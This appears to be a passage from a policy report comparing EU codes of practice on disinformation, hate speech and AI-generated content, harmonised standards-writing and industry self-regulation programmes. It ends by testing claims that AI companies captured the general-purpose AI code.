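| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |

Fact-checking measures fell most, by 64%. Google's and Microsoft's services dropped all of theirs. Meta kept nearly all of its own but warned that it might reconsider. TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did the same, so it could also withdraw if Meta did.

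Some of the cuts were reasonable. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they banned it, although the public would still benefit from knowing how well they enforced those bans. Other cuts had weaker justifications. LinkedIn considered fact-checking measures disproportionate to its risks, but its own risk assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as high.

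Companies probably cut their commitments partly because they expected to be audited. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from measures on media literacy and safe design, and argued that the terms were too vague. WhatsApp and Messenger, which mostly fall outside the Digital Services Act, changed their commitments least, but they had accepted few to begin with. The cuts also came in the same month as a change of government in Washington and Meta's announcement that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it is not possible to tell from the figures how much each of these factors contributed.

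### Evidence on whether signatories kept their word

The later evidence is mostly about fact-checking, and most of it comes from people with a stake in it. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2024), which has more than 50 member organisations, found that most major platforms were far from keeping their promises. It also accused some of misrepresenting their policies in their reports. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), EFCSN complained that some platforms were now formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years, while still presenting themselves as signatories. EFCSN's members would gain money and influence if platforms used more fact-checks, but the platforms' own reports support part of the complaint.

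*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared those reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, who assessed 50 agreements with platforms. On average, they rated their experience with Meta and Google as good or fair, and with TikTok as poor. Their most common complaint was that they rarely learned whether a fact-check had led to a label or reduced a post's audience. The ranking of companies is uncertain because the samples outside Meta were small, with only four agreements for TikTok and two for YouTube. The complaint about feedback is more reliable because it recurred across platforms and matched gaps in the companies' reports.

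An earlier assessment by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers, also found that most major platforms were struggling with these commitments in the first half of 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code*. The two studies may overlap, since Botan works in one of EDMO's hubs and surveyed the network's fact-checkers.

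Independent audits could provide better evidence. Platforms published their 2026 risk assessments and audits in late November and early December, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that makes them easier to compare. These audits follow the code's first full year under the Act, so they should give a first indication of whether outside checking improves on the companies' own reports.

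The Commission is still recruiting signatories to the disinformation code. According to Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, the French group QuotaClimat joined at the Commission's invitation in October 2026 and is the first signatory to specialise in climate information. New civil society members bring expertise, but they cannot make up for the measures that platforms dropped.

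### Test reports under the hate speech code

The hate speech code began in May 2016 with a simpler promise. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the Commission to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove content where necessary. The Commission then asked civil society groups to report posts over several weeks and record how the companies responded, and it published the results periodically.

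| Monitoring round | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The early improvement is impressive, but the code was not the only pressure on companies. A 2017 German law allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal content. The removal rate is also ambiguous, because some of the reported posts may have been legal and a platform can raise its rate by deleting too much. Response time is a fairer test, and the companies became noticeably slower to respond after 2020.

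These results still have an advantage over most figures in the disinformation reports. The groups that reported content could see for themselves what happened to their reports, so a company could not improve its score by omitting data.

A revised version became a code under the Digital Services Act in January 2025. Signatories now promise their best efforts to review at least two-thirds of reports from the monitoring groups within 24 hours. This is more demanding than the 2016 promise, which covered only a majority of reports, but well below what companies achieved in 2020 and close to their 2022 result. X, formerly Twitter, signed the revised code despite having left the disinformation code, so a company that leaves one code doesn't necessarily reject them all.

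### The code on AI-generated content

The second code under the AI Act concerns Article 50, which requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their systems' images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

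Drafting of the code on AI-generated content began in September 2025. Six independent experts wrote it over three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duties it covers began to apply, compared with 23 days for the general-purpose code. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission and the AI Board have since found the code adequate, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years.

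#### What the AI Office changed

The procedure was more open than the first one. All participants and observers could attend the technical workshops, and the European Commission published a list of participants, which writers had requested without success during the first drafting. The Commission's account mentions no provider-only workshops. Companies may still have met officials or the code's authors privately, so this is evidence of fairer formal access but not of equal influence.

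The text also separates measures that the Act requires from those that are purely voluntary. Providers had objected that the first code went beyond the law, and this separation gives them less reason to make the same complaint. Companies can also see exactly which measures they are not required to follow.

As with the general-purpose AI code, the AI Office appointed the experts and invited companies to sign before the official assessment was finished, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) shows. A serious gap in the final text would therefore have been just as hard to correct.

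It is unclear whether criticism of the first code caused the changes. They match what critics had asked for, and the AI Office had time to learn from the dispute. But the subject also gave the AI Office less reason to hold separate workshops. Article 56 mentions model providers ahead of other participants, while Article 50 has no such ranking. The duties also fall on AI companies, newspapers, advertising agencies and many other organisations, so there was no small group of regulated firms to invite. The revision of the general-purpose code will be a better test of the criticism's effect, because the AI Office will again be dealing with a few powerful companies whose signatures it wants.

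#### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission listed 266 on 18 November. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but also Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI-generated content the code covers, because one large provider of image generators probably accounts for more of it than a hundred small agencies.

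Meta signed this code after refusing the general-purpose one, which suggests that its decisions depend on a code's content or the burden of complying with it, rather than on a principled objection to European AI codes. Signing may also be more useful here, because a company that does not sign has to convince authorities in different countries that its own methods are adequate, whereas the general-purpose rules have a single supervisor. Amazon, which signed the general-purpose code, and xAI, which signed part of it, are not listed as signatories of this one.

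It is too early to know whether signatories are keeping their commitments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had explained how it would mark Claude's text, but a published plan does not show whether the marking works. Testing this should be fairly easy for images. A researcher can generate a thousand images, check how many have a detectable mark, then crop or compress the files and check again. Text is harder to test because a user can rewrite it.

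### Lessons for the general-purpose AI code

The disinformation code supports the case for restoring indicators to the general-purpose code, after the chairs removed them in the third draft. But a long list of indicators would not be enough, because companies left out much of the data requested in the disinformation code's reporting template. The AI Office could begin with a few figures that are hard to misunderstand, such as how many days outside evaluators had with each model, how many times a provider claimed an exemption from outside evaluation, and how many copyright complaints it received and answered. The office would then have to treat a blank answer as a breach of the commitment.

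The hate speech code offers a way to check some promises without relying on the companies' reports. Signatories of the general-purpose code promise to respect robots.txt files and to publish information about the crawlers they use. A group of publishers could set up test websites, use robots.txt to block those crawlers and record which ones visited anyway. This would miss data bought from other companies and crawlers that hide their identity, but it would cost little and need no access to trade secrets. The safety commitments are much harder to test this way because few outsiders can examine a model before its release.

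Platforms cut their commitments in January 2025, and AI developers could do the same when the general-purpose code is next revised. Its signatories can leave out only whole chapters, whereas platforms can drop individual measures. This makes it harder to withdraw unnoticed, but a company that dislikes one clause might give up the whole Copyright chapter. The Commission could ask any company that drops a chapter for a public explanation and compare it with the company's own documents, as Democracy Reporting International did with LinkedIn's risk assessment. The largest AI developers have shown no sign of a comparable retreat so far, even though the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

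Opening the AI Office's signatory taskforce to civil society groups would help mainly if they also received information about how signatories apply the code. Democracy Reporting International says that working with platforms within the disinformation code has led to timely policy decisions, but Botan found that fact-checkers had a recognised role and lacked the data to use it well.

### Where the comparison fails

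The older codes are a poor guide to what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. When platforms made their promises on disinformation in 2018, the EU had no specific law on the subject, so the Commission could require little of those that declined. Twitter could still leave the disinformation code in 2023 with little consequence beyond lost goodwill. The duties behind the general-purpose code, however, were in the AI Act before the first draft appeared, and they began to apply whether or not a company signed. Meta refused to sign but still has to document its models, respect copyright law and answer the Commission's questions.

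The codes also cover different subjects. Much disinformation is legal, and a government that forces platforms to remove it risks censorship, which is a good reason to prefer voluntary commitments. Censorship is much less of a concern in rules on how a company protects a model from theft or tests whether it can help someone build a weapon. Weak rules on disinformation may therefore reflect respect for free speech as well as pressure from industry, but free speech does little to excuse weak rules on model security.

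The disinformation code is stronger on transparency because its signatories publish their reports. Mündges and Park could therefore grade the reports and show that Twitter's was empty. Under the general-purpose code, companies send their full safety reports to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The Commission has far more power over AI companies than it had over platforms in 2018, but outsiders would not be able to tell if an AI company sent it a report as poor as Twitter's.

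## Comparison with technical standards and industry-run safety programmes

The AI Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists, and companies have a much larger role in writing standards than they had in writing the code. Some industries have run their own safety programmes for decades. These programmes offer better evidence about industry-written rules than anything in AI so far, because researchers have had time to measure pollution and accidents as well as what companies promised.

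### How JTC 21 writes standards

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which is now writing the standards the European Commission requested for the AI Act. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to the Commission, these standards deal with high-risk AI systems, so none could replace the code for general-purpose models.

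Experts join through a national standards body, which may charge a membership fee. They draft the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers. Each national body agrees its position in a "mirror committee", and only national delegations can vote. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry and then, normally, to a formal vote. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity.

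Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have a right to take part but cannot vote. The EU helps pay for their work. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, but this money has to cover their work on standards for every subject, not just AI.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) compiled a list of 143 people who mentioned the committee on LinkedIn or whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as involved.

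| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The campaign group counted companies and consultancies together to conclude that business had a 55% majority. The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The method may also overstate the share of consultants. The group saw no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to mention their work online, but a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

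By contrast, the European Commission later told the Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or who counted as independent.

Both claims could be true if many consultants described themselves as independents. By the campaign group's count, companies other than consultancies make up only 38% of the members. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends on whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

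A head count is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told the investigators that about twenty people follow the subject and at most five write the standards. Another expert described people from seven countries who supported the same point and turned out to share a line manager. Both spoke anonymously, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same company. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations, although heads of delegation must present their national committee's agreed position.

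Business was less prominent in drafting the code. Model providers made up 4% of participants at the first plenary and other industry 21%, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and none of them wrote the text.

A dispute over quality management is better evidence of influence than any of these percentages. An expert on JTC 21 said large US technology companies had pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. In that standard, "risk" means risk to the organisation, so a company following it could weigh harm to people against lost profit, whereas the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. Other experts objected, the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 began work on a new one. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

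### Late drafts and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC's original target for the standards was April 2025. By that month the target had moved to August, and Euronews reported that the standards would slip to 2026. A presentation on the Council of the EU's website attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the need for consensus, and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard.

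In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the draft would skip the formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

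This shortcut makes the early drafting more important. If a disability organisation notices a flaw during the enquiry, the standard could still be published with that flaw, and the organisation would then have to wait for a revision. Large companies are less likely to have this problem because they can afford to follow the text from the start.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work in international bodies. There is no direct evidence for this, and an ordinary disagreement, such as the one over ISO/IEC 42001, can easily take a year. Companies have gained time in any case, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

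### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 about the secrecy of the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission argued that a draft standard is not yet part of EU law, so the court ruling that gives the public access to finished standards does not cover drafts or minutes. It also said that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The rules on expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

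The last point is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but not a reason to hide their employers' names. The argument about drafts has a similar weakness, because once a standard becomes law, it is too late to influence the first version.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In April 2026, she asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had subjected their work to meaningful review. But she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies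 for more transparency and made several suggestions.

The Commission's review seems to be more than a formality. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. Seven officials are registered as observers on JTC 21. They can warn the experts early that a draft will fail, but they do not write the drafts.

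### Whether a standard would be easier to capture

A standard for general-purpose models would remove one source of industry influence. The Commission wanted large companies to sign the code, so each could ask for concessions in return. A standard takes effect without signatures once the Commission cites it, and a company that dislikes it can only try to prove compliance another way. National governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after it is cited.

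But a standard would give companies more control over the text. There would be no independent chairs, and employees of the regulated firms could write clauses themselves. Participants might not learn whom the others worked for. Any mistake would also have greater legal effect, because of the presumption of conformity.

A standard written in the usual way would probably be easier to capture than the code. The main safeguard would be the Commission's power to reject it, and the Commission might hesitate to do so after waiting several years for it. The risk would be lower if JTC 21 published the names of its members' employers and clients, and if people without ties to providers edited the most disputed parts.

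Another possibility is to keep the drafters independent and update the technical details more often. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a vetted group of independent researchers, housed in one of the Act's advisory bodies, maintain standards for testing models. Tests should measure what they are meant to measure, predict behaviour outside the laboratory, and give the same result when someone else runs them. For example, Meta had tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not with the model's safeguards removed, although anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply. A written standard could easily miss the next problem of this kind, because standards usually take years to produce.

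### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada and reached the United States in the late 1980s. The US trade association made participation a condition of membership. Members accepted principles and codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and accidents, then assessed their own progress. In the programme's first decade the association did not require outside audits or expel members for poor performance.

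Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on US chemical manufacturers, both members and non-members. They took each plant's releases of toxic chemicals from a federal register and weighted them by toxicity. They then compared these releases with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. This avoids blaming a company for being large or for making chemicals that are hard to produce cleanly.

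Members polluted more than comparable non-members, and they reduced their relative pollution more slowly after the programme began. Because emissions were falling across the industry, a member could truthfully advertise an improvement while falling behind non-members.

#### Why a code without sanctions attracts poor performers

Suppose, for example, that membership costs $1 million a year. The reputation it brings is worth $8 million to a heavy polluter and $2 million to a clean company, which already has a good reputation. Cleaning up would cost the polluter $10 million.

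If nobody checks, the polluter joins, changes nothing and gains $7 million. The clean company gains only $1 million, and might leave once customers notice that the polluter is also a member. If inspectors reliably expel polluters, the polluter doesn't join, because it would have to clean up to stay, and that would leave it $3 million worse off.

Expulsion therefore protects the programme's reputation, but the polluter keeps polluting outside it. Suppose a regulator also fines companies $5 million for polluting. The polluter now loses $5 million by staying out and $3 million by cleaning up and joining, so it cleans up. The programme needs inspections to make sure its members comply, and it needs a regulator to penalise polluters that aren't members.

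King and Lenox did not directly observe companies' reasons for joining. Large, well-known companies had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so some polluters were already members and did not join for the label. This casts more doubt on the explanation of who joined than on the finding that members improved slowly.

#### Later studies

In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data up to 2001 to try to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the effect of the kind of company that joined it. They found that members' plants had toxicity-weighted air emissions about 16% higher than they would have had outside the programme.

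In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents, estimating that membership reduced their likelihood by roughly two-thirds. Companies may have followed the parts of the programme that served their own interests, since an explosion costs the company itself a great deal, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours.

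In a third study, on reputation, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and King found that before Responsible Care, an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened afterwards. The programme was therefore valuable to its members even where it did not reduce pollution. But if investors stop blaming the whole industry for one company's accident, the other companies have less reason to make sure that company operates safely.

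The association later required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. The early results are therefore evidence about a programme without sanctions and should not be used to judge Responsible Care as it now operates.

### Peer inspection in US nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led the US nuclear industry to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a grade. The institute reports the results to the company's chief executive and does not publish them.

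The standard account is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the industry's main reason to cooperate. Companies believed that another serious accident anywhere in the country could close all their reactors, so one badly run plant threatened every company's investment. Chief executives learned at private meetings how their plants compared with everyone else's. Poor grades could also raise a company's insurance costs.

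Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of pressure from other companies. The institute criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. It told the company's board how serious the management problems were, and the top executives left.

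Safety indicators, such as the number of emergency reactor shutdowns, improved a great deal in the 1980s. The regulator was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island, so the institute can claim only part of the credit. The regulator and the institute both missed serious problems, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

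The US nuclear industry's approach would be hard for other industries to copy. Most US nuclear companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing another company's engineers how they worked. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies would worry more about commercial secrets. AI developers have the same problem, although they may be able to overcome it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies and published the results, but this was voluntary.

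### What AI companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, taking outside evaluations into account "as appropriate". They also promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

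The commitments had no inspectors or penalties. Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check, and many companies did so late or not at all. Lily Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), so by their count eight of the twenty signatories had none. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit and later missed its own deadline for the final version.

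Stelling and colleagues also graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the weakness came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, so a company with a weak framework had not necessarily broken its commitments.

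Breaches of the vaguer commitments are much harder to prove. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The Seoul text required transparency but set no deadline, so nobody could settle the dispute from the text alone.

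Companies' earlier promises to the White House, made in 2023, had similar results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was just over 50% overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Some companies may have had good security that they understandably did not describe in public, but the public then could not tell whether they had kept their promise.

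### How much of the EU code came from company practice

The chairs based much of the Safety and Security chapter on what companies were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before companies jointly promised such documents at the Seoul summit. The code then made a framework one of its central requirements. The first draft's exemption for sensitive commercial information also used a phrase from the Seoul commitments, "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

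*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the code's third draft with companies' public documents. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the companies' complaint that the draft was unrealistic, since several of them had publicly described similar practices. However, a relevant passage doesn't prove that a company was already doing everything the measure required.

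Starting from existing practice made the code easier to follow and quicker to write. It also let the companies partly set the baseline before drafting began. If none of them had thought of a precaution, the chairs had no example to copy and would have had to defend it as a new burden. Comparing drafts would not reveal this kind of influence, because the companies did not need to ask for changes.

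The chairs went further than the Seoul commitments in some important ways. For example, they set deadlines for incident reports and required outside evaluation, with exemptions.

### The conditions under which industry rules have worked

The nuclear institute had four advantages that the weaker programmes wholly or partly lacked. The table shows how far the EU code shares them.

| | Outside checks | Penalties | Regulator able to step in | Exposure to another firm's failure |
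|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None required | Expulsion possible but unused | Yes, but it enforced the law and not the programme | High after Bhopal, then lower |
| Nuclear institute | Regular inspections by peers | Higher insurance costs, pressure from other executives | Yes, and it could close a plant | Very high |
| Seoul commitments | None required | Bad publicity | None for the promises themselves | Uncertain |
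| EU code | AI Office, and outside evaluators with exemptions | Fines for breaking the Act | Yes, since August 2026 | Uncertain |

The AI Office has stronger legal powers than the nuclear institute, which relied on the federal regulator to close a plant. But it has far fewer inspectors for its task. The institute has several hundred staff for about a hundred reactors of a few well-known designs, while the AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 has to examine models that change every few months. If the Office cannot check much, the code could come to resemble early Responsible Care, with companies gaining the regulator's trust by signing and then mostly assessing their own compliance.

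A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, whereas a chemical company outside Responsible Care had no duties under that programme. This should make the code less attractive to a company that wants only to be known as a signatory. The effect will be weaker if signatories receive lighter supervision whether or not they keep their commitments.

Shared exposure is the hardest condition to create by law. A serious accident at one AI developer could lead to strict rules for all of them, which ought to give the others a reason to watch it, just as nuclear companies had reason to fear a careless competitor. But the marginal-risk clauses in some safety frameworks weaken this incentive, because they let a company use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse to relax its own limits.

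The AI Office could change this incentive a little by refusing to accept another company's release as a reason for weaker safeguards, and by requiring a provider that wants to use such a clause to report the dangerous model first. Insurers could also charge developers more for cover when outside evaluators give them poor results, as they did with poorly graded reactors. But insurers would need to see those results, and developers might go without insurance unless the law or their customers required it.

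## Was the code captured? The argument tested step by step

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than could have been". The Commission denied favouring anyone, and the companies' associations complained that the drafts were too strict. Deciding who was right requires a definition of capture that excludes unfounded accusations.

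### Why a small industry can beat a large public

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it became the standard reference for the idea. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics website, Stigler's argument rests on work by Mancur Olson, who had explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

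Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a weaker copyright rule would save five AI developers €20 million each and cost a million authors €150 each. The authors would lose €150 million in total and the developers would gain only €100 million, so the change would do more harm than good. But each developer has good reason to pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while an author who spent a week fighting the change would lose more in working time than the €150 at stake. Officials would therefore hear much more from the developers.

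The large technology companies have the means. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That sum covers all their EU lobbying on technology, not just the code, and it doesn't prove that they got what they wanted. The code also differs from Stigler's simple case because organisations represented authors, publishers and rights groups. Even an admiring anniversary article in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's theory.

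Depending on an industry for information can have a similar effect, even if the industry applies no pressure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know little about a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. If only the developer knows how long a safety test takes, it can exaggerate the time, and an honest official may then write an unnecessarily weak rule.

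### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied these routes in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows the four routes that came up most often and, for each, the closest parallel in the code's history.

| Route | Interviews | Closest parallel in the code |
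|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 | Companies' existing safety frameworks became a model for the Safety and Security chapter |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 | Provider workshops, private meetings and papers to member states |
| Influence on academics, for example through research funding | 10 | None documented among the chairs |
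| Managing information, for example by withholding it | 9 | Providers know most about the cost and reliability of tests on their models |

The interviews took place in early 2024, before work on the code began, and mainly concerned the United States. The numbers count the interviews that raised each route and don't measure how well it works. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. One of them, a former congressional staffer, said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. That concern is relevant to the code, which consists largely of technical details.

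Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news coverage instead in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). In 100 articles published around the negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits, they found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. Their count shows that such arguments were widespread, but it does not show whether they changed any rules. The claim about innovation is also not always evidence of capture, because it is true of some rules.

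### A test that the accusation could fail

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that people diagnose capture too easily. If witnesses saw a father and son quarrel days before the father's murder, they write, the police would have a reason to suspect the son but no grounds for a conviction. In the same way, an industry's motive for weakening a rule, or its benefit from a weak one, does not prove capture. They ask anyone who alleges it to provide three things:

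- a standard of the public interest that others can dispute;
- a shift in policy away from that standard and towards the industry;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This test is hard to pass. The best American candidate they know is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the market until it was abolished. Even there, they think it is still hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused the policy. A claim that fails the test may therefore still be true.

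The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the intent of the statute could serve as the standard, since elected representatives have agreed on it. For the code, that statute is the AI Act. Both sides in the dispute seem to accept this standard, though they disagreed about what the Act requires. In March 2025 members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from the Disruptive Competition Project, a blog that argues the technology industry's case, called the Act "the only relevant benchmark for success".

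Capture can also be strong or weak. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak if the rules still help the public but less than they would have without the industry's influence. Nobody has made a serious case that Europeans would be safer without the code, so the dispute is about weak capture. It is also mostly about what the two scholars call corrosive capture, in which companies make rules less demanding. The opposite danger, that established companies use strict rules to keep out competitors, needs to be considered separately.

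#### Lobbying, expertise and compromise

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a rule, and it often fails. Google and Microsoft lobbied when they sent papers to member states. This would amount to capture only if their papers, or similar efforts, moved the code away from the public interest.

Expertise can be hard to separate from lobbying because the same engineer may supply both. One check is whether the chairs would have accepted the same point from an independent scientist. They should drop a test that gives random results, whoever demonstrates the flaw. If they would have dismissed an objection from a university but accepted it from a company that might refuse to sign, they accepted it because of the company's bargaining power.

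In a compromise, the public gives something up and gets something at least as valuable in return, such as a signature that makes a large developer much easier to supervise. Outsiders usually see what the chairs gave up but have to guess what they got for it.

### The critics' argument in four premises

The critics do not set out their argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. Providers had better access to the drafting than other participants.
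2. The text moved towards what providers wanted.
3. Providers' pressure caused an appreciable part of that movement.
4. The result serves the public less well than the Act required.

The last three premises correspond to the parts of the test. The premise about access supports the one about causes, because people who frequently meet the drafters have more chances to persuade them. But a company could attend every workshop without causing any change to the code's text.

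#### Better access

This premise has strong support. Providers met the chairs in closed workshops, and in the last months they saw a revised text that the other participants did not have. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Disruptive Competition Project, objected, much as Google had, that developers were heavily outnumbered, but the participants had no vote on the text.

#### Movement in the text

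The evidence is mixed. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found "significant concessions", particularly in the last few months. They regretted the loss of draft protections for whistleblowers and criticised the narrow scope of the copyright measures. But they welcomed the end of the two-tier list of systemic risks and the survival of outside evaluation.

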